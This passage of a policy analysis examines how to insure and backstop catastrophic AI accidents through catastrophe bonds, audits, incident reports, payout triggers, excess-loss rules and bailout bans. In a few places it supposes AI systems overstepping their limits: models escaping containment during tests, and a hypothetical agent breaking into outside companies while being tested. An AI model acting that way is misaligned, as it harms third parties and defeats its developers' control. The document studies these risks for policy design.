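Developers could also buy cover from investors by issuing catastrophe bonds. To issue one, a developer sets up a separate company that holds the investors' money in safe assets and pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the company uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. The investors can't fail to pay, because they have put up the whole sum in advance.

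AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) calculates the coupon as

coupon = *e* + *m* × *e*,

where *e* is the share of the money that investors expect to lose in an average year and *m* is a multiple that rewards them for bearing an uncertain risk. With an expected loss of 2 per cent and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. All of these inputs are estimates, although older catastrophe bonds have had multiples of about 2 to 5.

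Bonds of that size could replace most or all of the insurer's $0.5 billion in the example, but not the government's $39.5 billion. Covering that layer with bonds at the same coupon would cost developers about $4 billion to $5.5 billion a year. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most about an eighth of the government's layer. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market.

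Investors in hurricane bonds can expect a storm to leave most of their other investments unharmed. For investors in AI bonds, a major AI accident would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares, so they might demand a higher return on the bonds or bet against those shares to protect themselves.

AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But Trout and colleagues note that investors might also stay away because they knew much less than the developers did, and conclude that bonds still need costly audits and risk assessments. AI Frontiers calls for an independent index of each developer's safety practices, with a higher coupon for a worse score. The bonds, like the expert survey, would therefore depend on someone being able to judge those practices.

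### Audits and who pays for them

Trout and colleagues suggest that, in return for a backstop, a government could set security requirements and ask for public disclosure and contributions to the cost. They add that the government could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private tester could produce.

CSIS proposes that governments license private bodies to check AI systems against measurable standards. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS research. A bill introduced in the House in July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire such bodies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in which certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Combining that protection with an indemnity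 could leave victims unpaid, because an indemnity covers only damages the developer legally owes.

Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 crisis, when sellers of securities could look for the agency that would give them the best grade. Supporters of verifiers reply that the government could revoke the licences of lenient ones. Weil answers that a government with the skill to judge the verifiers would have little need for them. Under a backstop, the government could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and paying it out of the fees, but officials would still have to recognize poor work.

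Weil would have insurers assess developers' risks, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a developer. But the insurer in the example loses $0.5 billion whether the accident costs $1 billion or $60 billion, so it has little reason to study what would make a bad accident far worse. Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight.

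He also argues that the same precautions prevent both ordinary and extreme losses, citing the containment failures in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. This is convincing for models that escape during tests, but less so for a terrorist who misuses a model after its release, because better containment during testing would not stop him.

The pool's members would also have a reason to inspect one another, as in the nuclear scheme, because each would owe $4 billion after the $60 billion accident.

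### The record of cyber insurers

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers would make AI safer. According to CSIS, they conclude that regulators should require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form rather than wait for insurers to collect the data. Trout and colleagues, who are more hopeful about insurance, report that after a cyberattack, lawyers sometimes keep the technical findings secret so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. Other companies then cannot learn from the attack.

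Trout accepts that a badly designed insurance requirement would do little good. He expects that if many companies had to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete on price, do little to assess risk and wait to see what claims came in. He would instead require only a few frontier developers to buy about $2 billion or more of cover, and only for catastrophic risks. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company.

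Insurers would probably not sell that much cover, so Trout hopes developers would form a mutual. If they did not, the government could threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly. He notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, whose owners benefit directly when losses fall. These cases show that mutuals can improve safety, but not how often they do. A mutual of five fierce competitors might also struggle to discipline its largest member.

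A negligence rule could weaken even a good insurer's efforts to prevent harm, because courts often compare a company's behaviour with common practice in its industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer could keep its claims down by making them all meet the current standard without ever raising it. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it met the standard, so the insurer saves money only by preventing harm.

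### Reports and breaches

CSIS proposes a voluntary database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for routine AI incidents, and compulsory reports of severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. It models the database on the American system for reporting aviation near misses, which removes names and gives people who report some protection from penalties. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

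Linking the price of a backstop to developers' reports could discourage honesty. Suppose reporting a near miss would raise a developer's fee by $40 million, and the government would discover a quarter of hidden near misses. The penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $160 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. The government could also promise not to raise the fee if the developer reported promptly and fixed the problem. It would then get better information, but the fee would reflect the developer's risk less accurately.

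Cancelling the cover of a developer that breaks the rules would hurt its victims if the cancellation also applied to past accidents. In the $60 billion example, they could lose the government's $39.5 billion because the developer had skipped an audit. The government could instead pay the victims and take over their claims against the developer, but that would do little to deter a developer that lacks the money to pay them.

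Penalties before an accident would work better. In Trout's compulsory scheme, a developer could not start a frontier training run unless it had taken part in the latest survey. The government could also require a developer that failed an audit to stop training until it had fixed the fault. Each month of delay might cost the developer more than a fine would, and no victim would lose cover.

Such a rule could also stop a developer that had done nothing wrong, if no insurer would cover it or the pool refused it. Weil thinks the system is working as it should when a company has to slow down because it can't afford its premium. Trout warns that halting AI development merely because nobody sells the insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". A government that makes cover compulsory therefore needs to make sure someone will sell it at a price that reflects the developer's risk and not just insurers'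 fear of a new market.

### Losses that money cannot repair

Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, about 267 times the loss in the example, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. A backstop could pay only a small part of that, and it would be useless in the worst case some experts fear, human extinction.

Charging developers a fee in advance could still make them more careful. If an agency valued the harm from a catastrophe at $16 trillion and experts put the chance that a training run would cause it at one in 10,000, the fee would be $1.6 billion. It would be a tax on risk rather than a payment for compensation. Trout designed his scheme partly for this purpose, because no court can make a developer pay after a catastrophe of that kind. But if the experts put the chance at one in a million, the fee would drop to $16 million. The objection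 that nobody can estimate such odds therefore weakens the case for this use of the fee more than the objection that money cannot compensate the dead.

Weil has instead suggested that courts discourage extreme risks by adding punitive damages when an accident comes close to catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger harm the developer had risked. Trout objects that courts might lack the power to award them, that their estimates would vary widely and that a developer might spend its money on lawyers instead of safety. A near miss would at least give the court some evidence of how the developer had behaved, which a survey before training cannot provide. However, a catastrophe might come without any earlier sign of danger, and then neither punitive damages nor a backstop would help.

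## Which terms of an AI backstop to fix in advance

CSIS wants Congress to settle three terms of an AI backstop before any accident: which model failures count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies the event. It predicts that lawsuits over what triggers the backstop would otherwise take up the programme's first decade. Its main evidence is a dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers.

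### The Merck dispute

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya reached Merck through accounting software used by companies in Ukraine. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and the insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. In August 2018, most of the insurers that later contested the claim on appeal refused to pay.

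A trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division upheld the ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), when $699 million was still in dispute. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover every act of ill will by a government. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. At 5 per cent interest, $699 million paid six and a half years late is worth about $509 million. Unless the settlement included interest, the delay could have cost Merck more than a quarter of the disputed money.

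The courts never decided whether Russia was responsible, because their reading of the exclusion made the question unnecessary. The appeal judges also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would cover. Insurers had to revise the wording themselves, and K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) reported that they were already proposing new war exclusions.

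Merck also benefited from a rule that courts read ambiguous insurance policies in the policyholder's favour. American courts tend to read ambiguous laws that let people claim money from the government in the government's favour, so victims of an AI accident could lose an argument over an equally vague federal trigger.

### Draft triggers and three accidents

Suppose Congress is choosing among four triggers, and three incidents each cause more than $20 billion of damage. In the first, an AI agent breaks into outside companies during a test. In the second, a criminal uses a model to attack companies for ransom. In the third, a faulty update to a model stops thousands of customers' systems.

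| Draft trigger | Agent in a test | Criminal | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acts outside its developer's control | Pays | Probably does not pay, because the model followed orders | Unclear |
| Someone uses a model to coerce the public or the government | Does not pay | Pays only if the criminal also had a political aim | Does not pay |
| A model is a substantial cause of the damage | Pays | Depends on how much the model helped | Pays |
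| The Treasury secretary declares an AI emergency | Depends on the secretary | Depends on the secretary | Depends on the secretary |

The trigger based on coercion, modelled on the terrorism programme, works worst. FDD argues that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber losses companies want to insure.

The "substantial cause" trigger is the broadest, but the criminal's case could take years to litigate. He might have used a model to find a security flaw but bought the malware and stolen passwords elsewhere. Experts would then have to judge whether he could have succeeded without the model. If he ran a freely available model on his own computer, investigators might find no record of what it did.

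Congress could avoid disputes over AI's role in an attack by covering any cyberattack above a certain size, whether or not AI was involved, though this would cost more. It could instead list the tasks that count, such as finding the security flaw or writing the malware, and pay if investigators found that a frontier model had done one of them. The list would need regular updates. In either case, the trigger should not depend on who the attacker was, since Merck's insurers had a consultant's report on that question and still could not resolve it in court.

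A trigger also has to fit the exclusions in private policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a lawyer could remove a business's cover simply by mentioning AI in a complaint. If a federal trigger used the same wording, claimants could get access to public money just by alleging that AI was involved. But if the federal trigger required proof, a hospital could be left with no cover from either source. Its insurer would refuse to pay because someone had alleged that AI was involved, and the government would refuse because nobody had proved it.

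The faulty update raises the question of what counts as one event. If 8,000 customers lose $3 million each, the total is $24 billion, but no single customer's loss comes close to a $20 billion threshold. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify what links losses into one event, and a statute could do the same by grouping all losses from one defect in one model. It would also need a time limit. If the damage spread evenly over 30 days, a 72-hour limit would count only $2.4 billion of the $24 billion, and the backstop would pay nothing.

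### Which losses and whose

Merck's policies listed the corruption of computer data as physical damage, so the court decided the appeal on the exclusion. If an AI backstop covered only "injury and property damage", the parties would also have grounds to dispute whether wiped computers counted as damage.

A promise to cover all economic loss would make clear which losses the government covers, but it would be expensive. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the 11 September attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths accounted for $14 billion and destroyed property for $42 billion. Much of the rest came from frightened people spending and travelling less. By that ratio, covering all economic loss would cost about 2.7 times as much as covering only deaths and property. A law could take a middle course and cover injuries, property, the cost of restoring data and perhaps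 90 days of lost income at businesses the accident hit directly. If the law let officials choose which losses to cover, the industries with the best lobbyists would probably get favourable treatment.

The choice of beneficiary affects whether victims are paid and how quickly. If the backstop reimburses insurers, a hospital whose policy excludes AI receives nothing. If it reimburses the developer, the hospital may have to wait for a court to find the developer liable. The government could instead pay the hospital once it proves its loss, then take over its claim against the developer. To give businesses a reason to buy insurance, the government could pay uninsured ones only 80 per cent of their losses if suitable cover had been available.

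The law should also explicitly exclude losses on a developer's shares and debt. Otherwise a lender could argue that its losses were damage from the accident too. A harder case is a hospital whose AI system stops because the developer has run out of money. The hospital suffers the same disruption as it would from a faulty update, but the cause is a commercial failure, so a backstop for accidents should not pay. Keeping the system running would also help the hospital more than compensation would.

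### Who decides, and by when

If courts alone could certify an accident, victims would get reasons for the decision and a right of appeal, but courts can be slow. Merck waited more than three years after suing for its first ruling. A Treasury secretary could decide in a day, but the secretary's department would have to find the money, and the government might have promoted or used the faulty model.

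Congress could assign a technical body, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to determine which model was involved and what it did. The Treasury would then only have to add up the losses, and neither body would have to judge whether the event was an emergency.

The law also needs to say what happens if the government misses the deadline. After the Boston Marathon bombing, the Treasury secretary never announced a decision, and a 30-day limit with no consequence would have changed little. The law could treat a missed deadline as provisional approval and release a tenth of the expected payment. For the $60 billion accident in the previous section, that would be $3.95 billion of the government's $39.5 billion. If one in five such payments later proved mistaken, the government would lose an average of about $0.8 billion per payment released, less whatever it could reclaim.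 If a missed deadline meant refusal, taxpayers would avoid that cost, but a hospital that could not pay its staff might close while it waited.

NotPetya also shows why the law must specify which date counts. The intruders broke into the Ukrainian software company before 14 April 2017, Merck's policies began on 1 June, and the malware struck Merck on 27 June. If coverage had depended on the date of the break-in, Merck would have had to claim on the previous year's policies.

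An AI model could carry a hidden fault for years before it causes damage. A backstop that covers only damage before its expiry date would miss late accidents, while one that covers every model released during the programme could leave the government paying in 2045 for damage caused by a 2028 model. Covering each model for a fixed period, such as five years after release, would give everyone a date to plan around, but victims of later accidents would need another source of money.

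### Testing the wording before a loss

The Treasury already runs an exercise that could expose such gaps early. Each year it describes a new imaginary terrorist attack (Federal Register, 2026), and insurers estimate how much they and the government would each owe. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

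The U.S. Treasury Department reports that insurers estimated their total losses at $14.6 billion, of which the government would pay $4.8 billion. Cyber losses came to about $12.9 billion, roughly eight times the losses from physical damage and injured workers, so a programme planned only around damage to buildings would have missed most of the total.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. They point out that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Trout and colleagues also recommend that the Treasury's insurance office commission AI scenarios.

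To test a draft law, the Treasury could describe the three accidents above to insurers, developers and a sample of their customers, and ask each group who would pay. Suppose hospitals expect their insurers to pay $12 billion after the faulty update, but the insurers expect to pay only $3 billion because of exclusions in their policies. Congress could then resolve the $9 billion difference before passing the law.

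An exercise for the AI backstop should also include the officials who would certify the accident. Insurers in the terrorism exercise are told that the event is terrorism, so it does not test whether the secretary would agree. For AI, officials could first receive the confused reports typical of the third day after an accident, then a fuller account on the thirtieth, and decide each time whether the trigger had been met. If two teams given the same facts reached different answers, the wording would need more work.

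Except in 2020, the Treasury's terrorism exercise has not asked about liability claims, because insurers find them hard to predict. This omission would matter more for AI, since claims against the developer could be the largest part of the loss. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could spread much further than a typical terrorist attack, but they expect underwriting discipline to keep the scenarios realistic. That is less certain when insurers have few AI losses to compare the scenarios with. The exercise is therefore better at finding unclear wording than at estimating how much money the backstop will need.

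### A $300 billion loss

Suppose the law gives the government a layer of $100 billion, above the $20.5 billion that the developer's insurer and the industry pool would pay. An accident then causes $300 billion of damage. The amount that nobody has agreed to pay is

300 − 20.5 − 100 = 179.5

billion dollars.

Officials would first have to share out the $120.5 billion they have. Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury secretary must tell Congress if losses are likely to exceed the limit, and then sets the share of losses that each insurer pays. A similar rule for AI would give each victim about 40 cents on the dollar. But officials would not know the total losses at first. If they guessed $150 billion and paid 80 cents on the dollar, the money would run out with half of the claims unpaid. They could more safely pay 30 cents at first and the rest once they knew the total.

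The government could then decide to pay victims the remaining $179.5 billion but give nothing to shareholders or lenders. How much it recovered from the developer would depend on the order in which creditors are paid. Suppose the developer has $60 billion left and owes $20 billion to lenders without collateral, and the government claims only the $179.5 billion it paid. If victims' claims rank first, the government recovers all $60 billion. If all claims rank equally, it recovers about $54 billion and the lenders get $6 billion. Congress would have to set this order before the lenders made their loans, since changing it after an accident would invite lawsuits. Lenders would probably charge more if they ranked behind victims, which would give developers a reason to borrow less or take more care.

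Sharing the excess across the industry would spare taxpayers but could harm the other developers. If the excess were $179.5 billion, five developers would owe $35.9 billion each, or $44.9 billion if the one that caused the accident went bankrupt and paid nothing. Few start-ups could raise that while investors were pulling out of AI companies. The government could instead borrow the money and recover it through a surcharge on AI services, though customers of careful developers would pay the same rate as everyone else. If customers spent $400 billion a year on these services, a 5 per cent surcharge would take about nine years to recover the full amount.

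A special administrator, a court-appointed manager, could keep essential services running while the company's owners and lenders took their losses. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in Britain in 2021, special administrators ran it with public money until a rival took over its customers. For an AI developer, the law would have to give the administrator access to the model, its engineers and its computing contracts. If the model had caused the accident, the administrator could safely keep the service running only if an earlier version still worked. Administration would not compensate victims, so it would have to be combined with one of the other arrangements.

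If excess losses were left to Congress, it could decide what to do after learning who had suffered and what the country could afford. But victims would have to wait, and the biggest companies would have time to lobby. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring the president to propose a compensation plan within 90 days and by setting in advance the order in which creditors are paid. It would then only need to decide how much money to add.

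### Would anyone believe a limit or a ban?

For victims, a $100 billion limit on government payments would be more reliable as a minimum than as a maximum. In 2008 and 2020, officials raised written limits within weeks or months when the first figure looked too small. If people saw an even chance that Congress would also pay the full $179.5 billion in losses above the limit, they would value the government's promise after such an accident at about $190 billion. Congress would find it harder to refuse injured people than investors, so a limit on payments to victims is probably less believable than a limit on payments to investors.

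The laws that Congress passed after the 2008 rescues are the best American evidence on banning bailouts. In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to a single failing firm, as it had done for AIG. The Federal Reserve can now make emergency loans only to solvent firms, through programmes that are open to many borrowers and approved by the Treasury secretary. Its own rule requires that at least five firms be eligible and forbids programmes meant to save specific companies from bankruptcy.

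These limits have affected how the Federal Reserve lends. Its corporate bond programme in 2020 and its loans to banks in 2023 were open to a whole market. But the limits restrict the rescue of one firm more than the rescue of many, so they could reward companies for taking the same risks as their rivals. A programme for exactly five AI developers would include the minimum number of firms but would probably break the rule against saving specific companies. A programme for the bonds of all large technology companies would be easier to defend.

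Congress also lifted other bans. In 2008 it had forbidden the Treasury to use the same source of money to guarantee money market funds again, and in 2010 it had required its own approval for new federal guarantees of bank debt. In March 2020, as markets fell, it suspended the ban on fund guarantees and approved new bank guarantees until the end of the year. The Senate passed the law 96 to 0. Officials used neither power, but lenders had learned how quickly Congress could lift a ban. In 2023, the government used a different law to protect uninsured depositors.

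Investors still seem to have taken the changes seriously, since Berndt and colleagues found that the expected chance of a bailout for the largest banks fell after the crisis. But Congress had also made banks hold more capital and created a way to wind up large financial firms at their creditors' expense, so the lending restrictions explain only part of the fall.

A "no bailout" law for AI would also have to define a bailout. If it banned only loans and guarantees, the government could still give a developer the same cash by prepaying $30 billion for five years of AI services. If it banned all financial support, the army might be unable to buy software from a company in financial trouble. If officials could decide what counted as support, the law would hardly bind them.

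Preparing for a developer's failure would probably do more than a legal ban on rescues to convince lenders that the government won't step in. If the failure would cause $30 billion of disruption and a rescue would cost $20 billion, lenders will expect a rescue even if the law forbids one. But if an administrator could keep the services running for $6 billion and limit the disruption to $5 billion, letting the owners and lenders lose their money would cost the country $11 billion. That is less than the cost of the rescue, so the government would have a reason to refuse it even after the crisis had begun.

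### How much to leave to officials

The best argument for discretion is that nobody can list every way AI might fail. Trout and colleagues describe how the worst known incidents went from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A Congress that listed covered failures in 2022 could easily have left out agents that break into other companies, and a rigid law might then deny help to victims only because their kind of accident was new.

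Firms can also take advantage of a fixed threshold. Suppose the backstop pays nothing until losses reach $20 billion, and then pays 80 per cent of everything above $5 billion. At $19.9 billion the government pays nothing, and at $20.1 billion it pays about $12.1 billion. A developer just below the threshold could gain billions by accepting a few doubtful claims. An official with discretion could refuse to count them, but a different formula would also help. If the government paid only the part of the loss above $20 billion, those claims would add at most $0.1 billion to the payment.

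One argument against discretion is that officials would use it when they had the least time and the most powerful people were lobbying them. A developer with friends in government could expect a generous reading of the rules, while a small hospital could not. The developer and its lenders would know this beforehand, so the developer might take less care and the lenders might charge it less interest. Victims could also lose out if officials wanted to protect the budget or avoid admitting that a model they had praised was dangerous. These problems would arise in every accident, whereas new kinds of failure might be rare.

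The argument about unknown failures justifies discretion over which events count, but not over who gets paid or in what order. A law could let officials add a new kind of accident, provided they published their reasons and Congress confirmed the decision within 60 days. The written rules on victims, lenders, deadlines and repayment would then apply automatically. Officials could not refuse to cover an accident that met the written trigger. A friendly official could still add an accident to favour a developer, but the developer would gain much less if the money went to victims and the government took over the victims' claims against the developer.
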